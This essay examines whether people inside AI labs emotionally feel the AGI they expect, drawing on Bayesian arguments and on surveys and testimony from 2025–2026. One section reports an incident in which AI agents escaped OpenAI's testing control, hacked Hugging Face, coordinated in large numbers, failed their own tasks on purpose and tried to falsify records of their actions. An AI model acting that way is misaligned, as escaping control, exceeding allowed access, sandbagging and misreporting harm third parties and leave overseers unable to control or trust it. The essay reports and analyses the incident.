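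Someone who gives AGI by the end of 2028 a 1 percent chance should think her estimate has at most a 50 percent chance of ever reaching 2 percent, at most a 10 percent chance of ever reaching 10 percent, and at most a 2 percent chance of ever reaching 50 percent. Similarly, if she holds a thousand separate beliefs at 1 percent, she expects ten of them to be true. If 200 of them later rose to 10 percent, she would expect 20 of those to be true, more than the original ten, so she should expect at most 100 to rise that far.

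The limit is just as tight for people who are nearly certain. Someone who is 99.99 percent sure should see at most a 1 percent chance of ever dropping to 99 percent.

The version for a single piece of evidence is easier to use. A and E can't both happen more often than A happens, so P(A given E) is at most P(A) divided by P(E). A result that she thought 80 percent likely can therefore multiply her credence by at most 1.25. The rise from 42 to 50 percent in Carlsmith's example is within that limit, but the jump from 18 to 50 out of fear is far beyond it, since 18 can rise only to 22.5.

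The same arithmetic shows that someone can reasonably update upwards every time a new model comes out, though people are sometimes criticized for it. If each of five releases has an 80 percent chance of raising her credence, all five will raise it about a third of the time, so five rises in a row don't by themselves show a mistake. But if she began at 1 percent, they can't have taken her much above 3 percent. If she is at 30 percent, either she has learned something other than what she expected or one of her numbers was wrong.

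Carlsmith borrows an example from Grace to show how growing worry can be reasonable. A boater thinks there is an 80 percent chance of a waterfall two miles downstream. If there isn't one, a sign after a mile will say so. Any waterfall has a 10 percent chance of being big enough to kill her, so her chance of dying is 8 percent. She will probably see no sign, and her estimate will then rise to 10 percent, although she will still expect to survive. A person who thinks AGI is likely and catastrophe unlikely might grow more worried in the same way as AGI approaches. But the boater's estimate rises by only two percentage points. If it jumps to 50 percent when no sign appears, her earlier figures don't explain the jump.

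None of this obliges anyone to defend an old estimate. Carlsmith says that a person who once said 0.1 percent and now believes 10 percent should just say "oops". The earlier number may never have come with any considered expectations about the future. He gives the example of someone who, when pressed for the probability that the next president will be a potato, says one in 10^50 and then changes it to one in 10^40. If she had meant the first number, she should have been almost certain never to reach the second, but she was only making up numbers.

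### When the claim is about a date

The rule also applies to claims about capabilities. A lab employee thinks it 70 percent likely that next year's best model will complete month-long projects unaided. If it does, she will put the chance of AGI by the end of 2028 at 60 percent, and if it doesn't, at 10 percent. With these invented figures, her credence today should be 45 percent. It will probably rise by 15 points and may fall by 35, but the two changes cancel out when weighted by their probabilities. If she plans as though the chance were 10 percent, and knows that watching a model finish such a project would take her to 60, she is in the same position as the woman who sold the ticket, because evidence she thought 70 percent likely can't raise a credence of 10 percent above about 14 percent.

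One complication with timelines is that the rule applies only to a claim that stays the same. In March 2025 Anthropic told the White House that it expected "powerful AI", able to match Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, in late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives reasons for scepticism. Because the prediction had fixed dates, a reader could have tracked her credence in it from month to month. But "AGI within three years" is a different claim each day, and someone who gives it 70 percent every year keeps moving her deadline. If AGI had the same chance of arriving each day until it came, a year without it should lower her credence in the original deadline from 70 to 55 percent, unless the models' progress pushed it back up.

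People also tend to state a timeline as a median, the date by which they think AGI is as likely as not to arrive. Medians don't obey the averaging rule. Someone who gives 2027 a 40 percent chance and 2040 a 60 percent chance has a median of 2040. When she learns which date is right, her median will either stay there or move 13 years closer. She should therefore expect it to shorten by about five years on average, but she would be wrong to shorten it in advance. Her mean date, late in 2034, does obey the rule. But the economists Augenblick and Rabin (2021) prove in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating* that no limit like 1/*k* holds for the mean of a quantity unless one knows how widely its possible values are spread, so a shift of several years in a few months does not by itself show that a forecaster has broken a rule.

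In the July 2026 podcast episode *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Rob Wiblin sorted the news by whether he had expected it. The continued growth in METR's time horizons impressed him, but he had expected it, so it didn't change his forecast. Five other developments surprised him, and he brought his timeline forward by about a year. He also quotes Paul Christiano, a US government AI researcher, who wrote in March 2026 that the world was around the 90th percentile of his 2021 timelines. If Christiano meant that he had given such fast progress only a one in ten chance, he could raise his credence in early AGI as much as tenfold without being inconsistent. Someone who in 2021 had confidently expected that progress doesn't have the same justification for feeling amazed by it.

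### Slow trends and beliefs that swing

Readers of Carlsmith's essay raised two objections to the way he used the mathematics. One was that careful forecasters can err in the same direction for years. Economists have studied interest-rate forecasts that did this. When rates are falling, a forecaster has to allow for a recovery, and each year that it doesn't come, she lowers her forecast a little. Her errors seem predictable in hindsight, but she had to average over possible futures in which rates went back up. In the same way, anyone who took seriously the possibility that AI progress would level off will have become steadily more confident in early AGI as progress continued, without any failure of nerve or imagination.

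This is a good objection to judging people by their record of revisions. Carlsmith's argument still holds only for people who would have predicted beforehand how strongly they would react, as he thinks he could have. In hindsight, it is easy to exaggerate how well one would have predicted this. Another reader recalled how ambiguous the public evidence had looked between 2018 and 2021. OpenAI had reported that the computing power used in training was doubling every 3.4 months, and at that rate a single training run would cost about a trillion dollars by 2025. Some people concluded that the growth would have to stop before AGI arrived. The reported rate turned out to be too fast, and the growth was easier to sustain than they had thought. Some of what feels obvious now, including to Carlsmith, was uncertain at the time.

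The other objection concerns moods. Carlsmith says that his worry rises and falls from day to day, and he doesn't think this is necessarily a fault, provided the averages work out. A reader replied that regular swings can't satisfy the rule. A move from 20 to 30 percent can be at most two-thirds likely. The move back down raises the opposite belief from 70 to 80 percent, so it can be at most seven-eighths likely. Someone at 20 percent should therefore think there is less than a half-percent chance of going up and down like this ten times in a row. If she expects to do it every week, she is breaking the rule.

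Augenblick and Rabin measure whether a person's credence moves too much by adding up the squares of its changes. If she eventually learns the truth, the expected total is *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is her starting credence. At 20 percent, that is 0.16. Each ten-point swing adds 0.01, so sixteen swings reach the total she should expect by the time the question is settled. They applied the measure to more than 3,000 people who forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014, and found that their credences moved about 20 percent more than they should have. Forecasters who moved too much on one question tended to do so on others.

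These were stated forecasts, and gut feelings may well vary more. Grace suggested to Carlsmith that people can hold only part of the evidence in mind at once, so different considerations dominate on different days. If Grace is right, a lab employee who feels on Monday that AGI is imminent and on Thursday that it is absurd has two readings of the same belief, and would do better to average them than to trust only Monday's.

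### What an unmoved gut is worth as evidence

Under the averaging rule, a credence of 18 percent today is inconsistent with a foreseen credence of 50 percent tomorrow, but the rule doesn't determine which one to change. A person with a phobia of flying knows that she will think a crash likely once she is on the plane, but she shouldn't raise her estimate before boarding. Carlsmith raises this case and calls the choice between the two credences a matter of judgement. He trusts his future self's estimate because that self will have seen more, and because he thinks people understand a word like "superintelligence" better once they have seen the thing it describes. He accepts that if he meets advanced AI and feels calmer than he expected, he should count that as evidence too.

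For claims about capabilities, his preference is reasonable if the future self will have used the system at length, but weaker if she will have seen a demonstration chosen to impress her. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (2021) found, in an experiment and in betting and financial markets, that people react too much to weak evidence and too little to strong evidence. If that holds for AI, an employee may overreact to a routine product launch and barely notice a result that should change her mind. Carlsmith has seen people underreact in this way. When a machine does something that once sounded frightening, he writes, people sitting in the same old apartment with the same back pain often conclude that it can't have been the frightening thing after all.

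The economist's calm today might also be evidence. Carlsmith still thinks that anyone who professes a belief without feeling it or acting on it should ask why, and that people who urge others to ignore their gut are sometimes trying to get past a useful defence. Whether her calm is evidence depends on whether she would have felt something if AGI were near. If the economist, at 70 percent, has a 90 percent chance of feeling nothing if AGI is near and a 95 percent chance if it isn't, Bayes' rule takes her from 70 to 69 percent, so her calm is almost no evidence. An engineer who has spent fifteen years watching demonstrations fail to become products might have a 30 percent chance of feeling nothing if AGI were near and a 90 percent chance if it weren't. In that case, her lack of excitement should take her from 70 percent to about 44.

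The engineer's feelings are based on relevant experience, while the economist's come from a long run of ordinary days. Carlsmith makes the same point about death, since he thinks the gut feeling that one will never die is hardly evidence at all. He seems right to have discounted his own feelings about AI, because they changed so easily when he heard a human-sounding voice or saw a cartoon town. That doesn't mean an experienced engineer should discount hers.

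### Filling in the details

*Alignment, Goals, and The Gut-Head Gap*, a blog essay reviewing a technical paper on the dangers of AGI, offers another explanation for Carlsmith's surprise. It argues that if he was miscalibrated, it was because he had not imagined the future in detail. He had accepted abstract claims without working out what would happen in offices and shops if they were true. The essay describes the gut as primarily a "lazy narrator" that leaves out such details.

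The two diagnoses suggest different remedies. Someone who has miscalculated can redo the sum in a few minutes, but someone who lacks a mental picture has to build one, and the essay tries to help with two stories. In the first, AI systems take over data entry and customer support, become personal assistants and staff trading firms, and life stays recognisable. In the second, which runs from 2024 into the 2030s, companies gradually hand their decisions to AI systems until people own a dwindling share of everything and can't reverse the decline.

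Both stories are easy to picture, but they can't both come true, and the essay presents neither as the most likely future. So detail can make a belief feel real without showing that it is justified. Each added detail also makes a story less likely to happen as told. If a story has ten steps, and each has an 80 percent chance of following from the last, the whole story has about an 11 percent chance of happening. A reader who finishes the second story feeling that AGI is near may feel it more strongly than her evidence supports.

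Carlsmith's later essay *fake thinking and real thinking* describes an exercise that guards against this. When he wonders whether AI will be able to do research on making AI safe, he pictures people he knows at Anthropic trying to get such research out of a future version of its model, Claude. In one version they struggle, in another they wrongly think it is going well, and in a third it does go well. He also pictures himself confidently predicting success while they fail, and predicting failure while they succeed. The scenes needn't be complete, because their purpose is to remind him that the question has an answer. The economist could picture an empty call centre three years into her ten-year study, and then a busy one, with a rival publishing the study she gave up. Having imagined both, she is less likely to think one is probable just because it is vivid.

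Carlsmith worries that some people's gut feelings will never catch up with the argument. C. S. Lewis wrote about children playing at burglars who fall silent when they hear what may be a real footstep in the hall. Carlsmith imagines children who hear the footsteps get louder and work them into the game. People who talk about short timelines all day could treat each new model the same way.

### Can a theorem about credences bind a feeling?

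The proof of the averaging rule applies to credences, which are numbers between 0 and 1 that a person revises as she learns. In the experiments with electric shocks, fear barely varied with the odds, so there is no reason to expect today's fear to equal the average of tomorrow's. Feelings can also change without any error. A woman who is certain that her elderly father will die may grieve only when he does, and a bookmaker couldn't exploit that delay to make money from her. Carlsmith half concedes this when he writes that "realization is an art distinct from belief". His comparison with death shows how a known fact can become vivid, but not that someone who feels it late has broken a rule of probability.

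The rule does apply to whatever a person is prepared to act on. In the 1920s the philosopher Frank Ramsey argued that a degree of belief is roughly the extent to which someone would act on it. He rejected defining it as the strength of a feeling, because people feel almost nothing about the things they take most for granted. Felt belief can lead a person into a losing bet only through what she takes for granted when she acts. An actuary who calmly redesigns a pension scheme around AGI therefore has nothing to correct, but someone who is frightened every night and still plans for an unchanged world does.

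So Carlsmith's mathematics can't establish that people ought to feel AGI in advance, but his last section gives a different kind of reason for doing so. He recalls the end of *Schindler's List*, when Oskar Schindler, who has saved more than 1,100 people, counts how many more he could have saved by selling his car and gold pin. Carlsmith expects people to look back on the years before AGI in a similar way, and he wants them to consider that future judgement while they can still act on it. He also allows for the opposite regret. If AGI turns out to have been a fantasy, he suspects he will think he was foolish, not just unlucky. He adds that trying to make a disaster vivid isn't good for everyone.

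Even a person who accepts all this shouldn't always do today what she expects to do later. Suppose the economist has the lab employee's 45 percent credence and must choose, as before, between a long study, worth 10 in an ordinary future and 2 after AGI, and a quick one worth 6 either way. The long study is worth 6.4 to her today, so it is the better choice. There is a 70 percent chance that the model will do well and her credence will be 60 percent next year. The long study would then be worth 5.2, and she would prefer the quick one. She can expect this and still be right to prefer the long study now. But if she can wait a year without losing anything, she can choose the quick study if the model does well and the long one, then worth 9.2, if it doesn't. That plan is worth 6.96, more than starting either study today.

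## What has made people inside the labs start to feel it?

Carlsmith hoped that people could come to feel AGI early by imagining it carefully. People at the labs who describe how their own feelings changed usually credit an event instead, such as an hour with a new model, an unpublished result or a hacking incident.

An event like that may surprise someone, so that her credence rises and her feelings follow. Or it may only make vivid what she had already predicted. To tell which happened, we would need to know what she would have said the day before. Almost nobody writes that down, so we have to infer it from what she had said and done earlier, and from how precisely she can describe her mistake.

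### Trying a new model

In late 2025 Altman told the economist Tyler Cowen that GPT-3, a language model OpenAI released in 2020, gave "a glimmer of something that felt like the spiritual Turing test" (Conversations with Tyler, *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*). Alan Turing had proposed that a machine might count as intelligent if it could pass for a person in conversation. Altman had helped to found OpenAI to build AGI five years before GPT-3, so he already knew the idea, but now he had a model he could talk to. He may also have learned how much a language model would improve just by getting bigger, which few people knew in 2020. His researchers were better prepared for that improvement. Jakub Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, an essay he wrote as OpenAI's chief scientist, says that the company had "deeply internalized" the returns to more computing power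 by around 2017.

The glimmer did not change every habit at OpenAI. In the same interview, Cowen asked why the company hadn't built its staff a time-saving tool that Altman thought someone could build. Altman replied that nobody there had tried, and that people "get stuck in their own ways of doing things."

Statements made in the week of a product launch are weaker evidence. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its leaders spoke openly of the arrival of AGI, as did Jensen Huang, the head of chipmaker Nvidia, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). They may have meant it, but they were also selling the model or the chips it runs on.

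### Handing over the work

In the winter of 2025–26, many engineers began giving whole tasks to coding agents, AI systems that write and run software with little supervision. By June, Anthropic was reporting that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the company's internal code (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). In September, OpenAI said that its researchers were getting 3.1 days of machine work for each day of their own (The Next Web, *OpenAI's chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*). If a machine's day counts the same as a person's, the researcher does a little under a quarter of the work.

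Neither figure measures how anyone felt. But handing over work happens every day, unlike watching a demonstration, and that difference ought to matter. The students in Haifa who learned the odds by pressing buttons were guided mostly by recent outcomes. Most people's recent experience is of days when AI changed little. An engineer who gives an agent her hardest task each morning, and finds it done after lunch, has had a different experience. She plans her week around the agent without having to remind herself that AI can do her job.

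Whether she learned anything depends on what she believed in 2025. If she trusted the published trend in the length of tasks AI could complete, she could have predicted roughly what the agents would do that winter, and using them only made the prediction feel real. If she doubted, reasonably, that test scores would carry over to real projects, the agents' work was evidence that they did.

Her new habits also concern the present more than the future. The agent makes it easy for her to believe that software engineering has changed, but to feel that AGI is near, she also has to expect the change to continue. Someone can take this year's agent for granted and still expect next year's to be much the same.

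### Mathematicians in the autumn of 2026

AI began to solve famous math problems. On September 8, OpenAI revealed that an unreleased model had proved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, each of which carries a million-dollar prize. In November, a mathematician at Anthropic used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about the distribution of prime numbers that had gone unproved for more than 150 years.

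Results like these bear on mathematicians' own careers, which people tend to think about harder than a date for AGI. If a graduate student reads the news and decides she is now less likely to stay in academic mathematics, that is still a stated belief, because she can report it and go on writing her thesis exactly as before.

She has probably learned something, though, because if she had fully expected AI to prove such theorems in 2026, she would already have lowered her hopes. Her whole department could lose hope in the same week even if its members' earlier estimates were well considered, because they have all seen the same surprising news. They have also seen one another's reactions, and their worry can lower a student's estimate even if she hasn't read the proofs.

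### A night at the office in 2023

Staff at a lab can have this experience long before anyone else because they work with unreleased models. Pachocki's essay contains the most detailed account. In mid-2023, an internal project called RLSlow produced the first results that convinced him OpenAI could scale up the training of reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer. He and a colleague stayed at the office that night. He writes that they were trying to take in "the sobering fact" that they would see machines meaningfully smarter than themselves in their lifetime, rather than thinking about test scores or products. They also wondered how to alert other people.

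The result was news to Pachocki, who until then had not been confident that the method would scale. But the conclusion that kept them up was one their employer had assumed from the start, and Sutskever had led the staff in chanting about it some months earlier. "In our lifetime" isn't even a short timeline. Learning something about a training method seems to have made Pachocki feel what he had long accepted about the future. He was writing three years later, in an essay that argues for slowing down, so he may remember the night as more solemn than it was.

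OpenAI did not release its first reasoning model, o1-preview, until September 2024, so the public could not react to the same thing for more than a year. The people who joked about what Ilya had seen have a little support, because OpenAI did have a striking unpublished result in the months before the board dismissed Altman. However, Pachocki doesn't connect that result with Sutskever, and Sutskever's chanting began before it.

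More recent accounts are similar but vaguer. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, said his concerns came from seeing firsthand how fast AI systems were improving, according to NPR's *Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried* (2026). In November, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources and reported that recent breakthroughs at the two companies "have shocked researchers". But "shocked" is the reporter's summary of what anonymous people told her, and most of her article is about whether anyone can control these models, not how capable they are.

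Insiders differ from everyone else partly because they use new models earlier. Suppose an employee works with a model six months before the public gets one as good. If the length of task that models can complete doubles every 3.6 months, as METR estimates, hers can handle tasks about 3.2 times as long. When the best public model can complete tasks that take a skilled person 27 hours, hers can complete tasks that take about 85 hours, or two working weeks. If she seems to have better intuition than an outsider, it may be only because she has seen the evidence sooner.

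She can also use far more of it. Michael Parekh (2026), in *The Labs 'Live in the Future', and Fear It*, compared a research run at Anthropic with what customers can buy. The run used 31 million tokens, the words and parts of words that a model reads and writes, in about 36 hours. He estimated that someone who used a $200-a-month plan to its limit would get about 3 million in that time, and a typical subscriber uses much less. His estimate is rough because he had to infer both the plan's limits and the cost of an unreleased model. Still, someone who has left a model working on a theorem for a day and a half has had a different experience of AI from someone who has only asked a chatbot for recipes, even if both have read the same forecasts.

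### After the attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents escaped OpenAI's control during testing and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Altman called it "the first security incident that I have felt very viscerally" in a podcast interview quoted by Forkast. His wording implies that he had known about earlier incidents without feeling them.

The blogger Scott Alexander found this baffling. In *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*, he points out that Altman has read the literature on AI risk, in which such an attack is one of the most ordinary predictions. He contrasts Altman with Yudkowsky, who tends to answer questions about such events by saying he has imagined them so often that they can't affect him. Alexander would have trusted Altman more if he had said the same. He also allows that Altman may have been performing concern, although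 OpenAI did pause some of its training, which would be an expensive thing to do just for show.

Alexander has a good case, at least on what AI could do. Barry (2026), in *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face*, argued that Epoch AI, the research group he writes for, already expected the best models to be capable of this kind of attack, based on expert assessments and tests of hacking ability. Altman had better access to such tests than Epoch did. His reaction looks like that of someone who already knew the risk and then saw it happen at his own company.

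Several OpenAI employees reacted as though the attack on HuggingFace confirmed what they already thought. In *OpenAI Model Hacks Into HuggingFace During Cybersecurity Evaluation*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Micah Carroll of OpenAI, who wrote that if this didn't convince people that AI acting against its makers' intentions would be a key concern, he didn't know what would. Carroll was trying to convince others and gave no sign that the attack had changed his own mind. His colleague Leo Gao reacted with a forecast, writing that "this is the least scifi the world will ever be".

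The reaction of Roon, a pseudonymous OpenAI researcher with a large following on X, is harder to interpret. Alexander thought he seemed "spooked". But Roon also said that an argument from 2023 had held up well, namely that any pause in AI development should wait until AI was good enough to help with safety research. Alexander agreed and said that AI was now good enough. If Roon thought so too, he may have been frightened because a moment he had planned for had arrived, not because it surprised him.

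The clearest case of someone learning something is Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher and one of the outside investigators whom OpenAI let examine the incident. In Cotra (2026), *the hugging face attack surprised me*, she lists five things she had been "very wrong about going in". She had assumed that a few agents got out separately, when about 1,200 had been working together. She had also misjudged how much they communicated, what they were after, how willing they were to fail their own tasks for the good of the group, and how hard they would try to falsify the records of their actions. The facts contradicted her earlier beliefs on all five points, so she wasn't just feeling an old prediction more strongly. She wrote the list afterwards, but the mistakes are specific and unflattering, so she probably didn't make them up.

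Cotra learned more from the incident about how AI behaves than about when AGI will arrive. She says that the agents' feats exceeded her expectations, but also that she "continues" to expect extremely rapid advances, so her timeline seems not to have changed. Her most quoted line is that the incident "feels like" more than halfway to a full AI takeover. Some readers took this as a prediction of a takeover within six months. She clarified that she expected agents would probably be able to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company by then, which might or might not lead to anything worse. "More than halfway" describes how far the incident went toward a takeover, not how likely a takeover is, and readers easily confuse the two when a sentence begins with "feels like".

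Other specialists made the same kind of mistake as Cotra. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who has written some of the best-known forecasts of fast AI progress, told NPR that he had expected the agents to be more selfish and to inform on one another. Altman described his visceral reaction about a month before the investigators published these details. He may have known more than the public did, but he probably wasn't reacting to what surprised the specialists most.

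In September, Aidan Clark of OpenAI asked "for the first time" whether things were moving too fast. His question is closer to a felt expectation of AGI than most of the others because it is about pace. "For the first time" tells us when his view changed, but not why. Within about two weeks that season, the investigators published their report, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and announced the Millennium Prize proof, and Coxon resigned. Any of these events, or a combination of them, could have prompted the question.

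A few people tried to react to another company's accident as if it were their own. Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* reports that Ethan Perez, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, wrote that the right response was "to act as if the Hugging Face incident had happened to us". People who know someone who has been through a flood are more likely to insure their own house, so he may have been right to think that a rival's accident could have some of the same effect as one's own.

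### People with nothing to post

These accounts come from people who had a reaction and chose to describe it. Suppose 1,000 people at a lab live through the same incident and it changes how 50 of them feel. If half of those 50 post about it, and one in a hundred of the others posts that they feel the same as before, readers will see 25 posts reporting a change and about 10 reporting none, so roughly 70 percent of the posts will describe a change that 5 percent of the people felt. A survey of the whole staff would be more useful because it would also count the people who felt no different, although people with strong feelings about AI might be more likely to answer it.

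Outside the labs, unmoved people did speak up. When Platformer's columnist posted about the incident on Bluesky, some replied that it was a marketing stunt, some that software can't have intentions, and some that the agents were only imitating the science fiction in their training data. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* treats these replies as excuses to stop thinking. The police got involved, which makes the marketing theory hard to believe. But someone who does believe it has no reason to feel anything about the incident, so that reply shows disbelief rather than a gap between belief and feeling. According to Alexander, Cowen even took some comfort from how little harm the attack had done.

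People who do report a change may also be wrong about its cause. Someone whose expectations shifted gradually over two years will probably name a particular night when asked when it happened, because that makes a better story. People at the labs have other reasons to tell such a story. Axios observes that nobody is better placed than they are to see the pace of progress or has more to gain from keeping it up. Saying that they are awed by their own product can help sell it, and saying that it frightens them can help win support for regulation.

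Silence is even harder to interpret, because people with very different expectations can both be unsurprised. One reader told Cotra that the incident hadn't surprised them, that they didn't follow the technical details of these models, and that they wanted to know why they weren't surprised. Yudkowsky was also unmoved, after expecting something like it for years. If neither had written anything, nobody could have told them apart. A lab could distinguish such people among its own staff by asking everyone, before a major release and again a month later, what they expect the next model to do and what they are planning for the following year.

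## How many people inside the labs feel it?

Anthropic surveyed its own staff in August 2026. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compared the answers of 1,334 employees with those of 10,980 US adults. Of the employees who answered, 91 percent expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39 percent of the adults. This is about as close as anyone has come to counting what people inside a lab expect. But the survey measured abstract beliefs. It asked employees what AI would be able to do, not what they were planning, so an employee could give that answer and still plan as though nothing will change.

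### What Anthropic asked

Both groups saw a list of eight tasks, from writing an everyday email to making a Nobel-level scientific discovery. They had to say when AI would be able to do each one as well as a skilled professional, whether or not any company would use it that way. The polling firm Morning Consult surveyed the public through an opt-in online panel and weighted the results to match the US population. Anthropic polled its own staff over four days, included every department, and did not weight the answers. *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (Park, 2026), a Korean summary of the survey, describes these conditions in detail.

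Between 12 and 21 percent of the public answered "don't know," depending on the question, and the percentages exclude them. If the Nobel question drew a typical share of these answers, only 31 to 34 percent of all the adults who saw it said that AI would reach that level by 2030. Employees could skip a question but couldn't choose "don't know."

Many employees didn't answer the survey. Anthropic had about 3,000 employees in late 2025, according to Entrepreneur's *Anthropic Engineers Sound the Alarm About AI*, and more than 5,000 by November 2026, according to *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026). So the 1,334 respondents were probably between a quarter and 45 percent of the staff. People who are excited about AI may be more willing to answer questions about it, which could inflate the 91 percent, but probably not enough to matter much. If 30 percent of the staff answered, the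 true share would be below half only if fewer than a third of the rest expected a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. The non-respondents would then have to be more sceptical than the general public, which is hard to believe of people who chose to work at Anthropic.

The 91 percent is a share of people and doesn't measure how confident each of them is. An employee who thinks the discovery is 55 percent likely would presumably give the same answer as one who thinks it is 99 percent likely. The same result could therefore come from a company full of people who lean slightly towards yes or from one where everyone is certain.

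A Nobel-level discovery isn't AGI either. A system could explain a disease that had puzzled biologists for decades and still be unable to run a small business. Some people might say that AI made such a discovery in the autumn, when it proved famous theorems. Morning Consult repeated its poll with 7,613 adults in late September, about two weeks after OpenAI announced its Millennium Prize proof. The share expecting a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 had risen from 39 to 44 percent, the largest change in any answer. The proof may have caused the rise, though many respondents had probably never heard of it.

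### The same present and a different 2030

The employees and the public largely agreed about what AI can already do, but they disagreed about the next four years, both on scientific discoveries and on their own work. On average, employees expected AI to be able to do 75 percent of their own work by 2030, while US workers expected 28 percent of theirs. Over half the employees, but only 5 percent of US workers, thought it would be able to do at least 80 percent.

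The figures for people's own work exaggerate the disagreement, because the two groups do different jobs. An engineer who says 75 percent and a nurse who says 28 percent might agree about what AI will be able to do, since nursing includes physical work, such as turning a patient over in bed, that can't be done by writing code. The Nobel question is a fairer comparison because everyone was judging the same task.

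Sacher and colleagues think the groups differ mainly in their experience of AI. Among US adults who use AI at work, 26 percent said that it cuts the time for a suitable task to a quarter or less, compared with 59 percent of the employees. The employees also work alongside many agents. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (2026) that by August the company's interactive agents were working six hours for every hour worked by an employee. Even staff in non-technical jobs would have needed half their week to read everything their agents wrote.

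This fits the button-pressing experiment in Haifa. An accountant in Ohio and an accountant at Anthropic can both know that AI writes good reports, but only the one at Anthropic has watched it do most of her work since spring. If experience explains the difference, the survey may have measured some felt belief after all, because the employees' daily work would be shaping their answers.

But the employees differ from the public in other ways. People who expected rapid progress were more likely to apply for a job at Anthropic, and some employees have used models that nobody outside the company has seen. The survey's data could help separate these explanations. If saving time at work is what raises people's expectations, US adults who save as much time as Anthropic's staff should expect nearly as much from AI in 2030. If their answers are closer to those of other US adults, selection or inside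 knowledge must explain more of the gap.

Sacher and colleagues also put each person's answers into an economic model to see what growth they implied for the United States in 2030. The median was 5.4 percent for the public and 17.1 percent for the employees. Zhou (2026) points out in *How AI Is Reshaping Work* that the economy would double in about four and a half years at 17.1 percent a year. The typical Anthropic employee would still fail the LessWrong contributor's test of 50 extra percentage points of growth, which is another reason to doubt the test.

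The 17.1 percent figure, though, was calculated with a model from answers about time savings, adoption and so on. Nobody at Anthropic stated it, and an employee might be startled by what her answers imply. If so, she would be in the same position as Carlsmith when he read about the simulated town.

### A panel that said 2050

Forecasters outside the labs seem to expect much slower progress. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute polled AI experts and superforecasters, people with unusually accurate records in forecasting tournaments. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published in June, reports a median date of 2050 for the experts and 2047 for the superforecasters, assuming the milestone arrives this century.

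But their milestone was much harder to reach, because it required AI to outperform professionals at the 90th percentile in every occupation that is mainly non-physical. Suppose there are 100 such occupations and AI has a 98 percent chance of mastering each one by 2030. If the chances were independent, it would have only a 13 percent chance of mastering all of them. They aren't independent, since a better model helps with many jobs at once, but one occupation that AI is slow to master could still delay the date by years. Someone could therefore expect a Nobel-level discovery in 2028 and still agree with the panel about 2050.

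The panel also answered before the attack on Hugging Face and the autumn's mathematical proofs. Someone would have to ask the staff and the forecasters the same question in the same month to find out how far they disagree.

### What an earlier survey picked up

Anthropic had already surveyed 132 of its engineers in August 2025 and interviewed 53 people at length about how AI was changing their work. The questionnaire, Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey*, asked about habits, such as the share of a person's work that involved AI a year earlier. Habits can show what people take for granted. But the questionnaire began by asking for the respondent's name, and employees who have given their names may hesitate to tell their employer that they find its product disappointing.

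In the interviews, one engineer spoke of coming to work to put himself out of a job, a line Entrepreneur used in its headline. He was describing what his working day had come to mean to him, which is much closer to felt belief than a forecast for 2030 is. We can't tell from one remark how many of his colleagues would have said the same, but it does suggest that interviewers who let people talk will learn things that tick-box questions and forecasts leave out.

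### One man's comparison of two companies

Anthropic's surveys cover only Anthropic, so comparisons between companies have to rely on testimony. The best-known comes from Jacob Coxon, who spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from an enormous amount of text. *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (Revkin, 2026) reprints the statement Coxon posted when he resigned in September.

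Coxon wrote that people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. His explanation for why they keep building it differed by company. Many people at OpenAI, he wrote, "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". He said people at Anthropic understand the stakes well but are locked in a race because they believe no one else will act responsibly.

"Deeply internalized" is close in meaning to felt belief, but Coxon was talking about danger. An engineer at OpenAI might be so sure of superintelligence by 2028 that she can't imagine her daughter having a career, and be delighted about it. She would count as someone who hasn't internalized the stakes, although she feels the AGI as strongly as anyone at Anthropic. So even if Coxon is right about both companies, their staff might feel the AGI equally strongly and differ only in how much it frightens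 them.

He also doesn't say how he could tell. He can't have inferred it from OpenAI's staff continuing to build AI, because by his own account Anthropic's staff do too. He presumably relied on conversations, which are good evidence about the people he talked to. But people who worry about AI tend to find one another, and a researcher on one team meets only some of the people at a large company.

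Timing is a bigger problem, because Coxon worked at OpenAI first and so was comparing an earlier OpenAI with the Anthropic of 2026. The models improved a great deal in between, and his former colleagues may have changed their minds since he left. Micah Carroll, Leo Gao and Jakub Pachocki, all of OpenAI, sounded as though they had internalized something. These three don't refute Coxon, who said "many" rather than "all", but they do show that the companies differ in the proportion of people who feel it, which nobody has measured.

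The summary line above Chivers (2026), in *AI researchers say industry is ‘gambling with our lives’*, misstates Coxon's comparison. It describes him as warning that the AI industry as a whole had not internalized the stakes, which is the opposite of what he said about Anthropic. The article itself distinguishes between the two companies, as Coxon did.

Others who know Anthropic are less sure that its staff still share one outlook. Three former employees and two other people familiar with the company told Nolan that it had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew. Most early employees came from the AI safety community. If Anthropic grew from 3,000 to more than 5,000 people in about a year, at least two in five of its staff are recent arrivals. OpenAI also took on many newcomers after it launched ChatGPT.

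The newcomers may still expect a great deal from AI, since the August survey was so lopsided. A salesman who joined in the spring could well have learned what the models can do by using them every day, without ever reading an essay on AI risk. As a company grows, its staff may become less afraid of AI on average but still expect as much from it.

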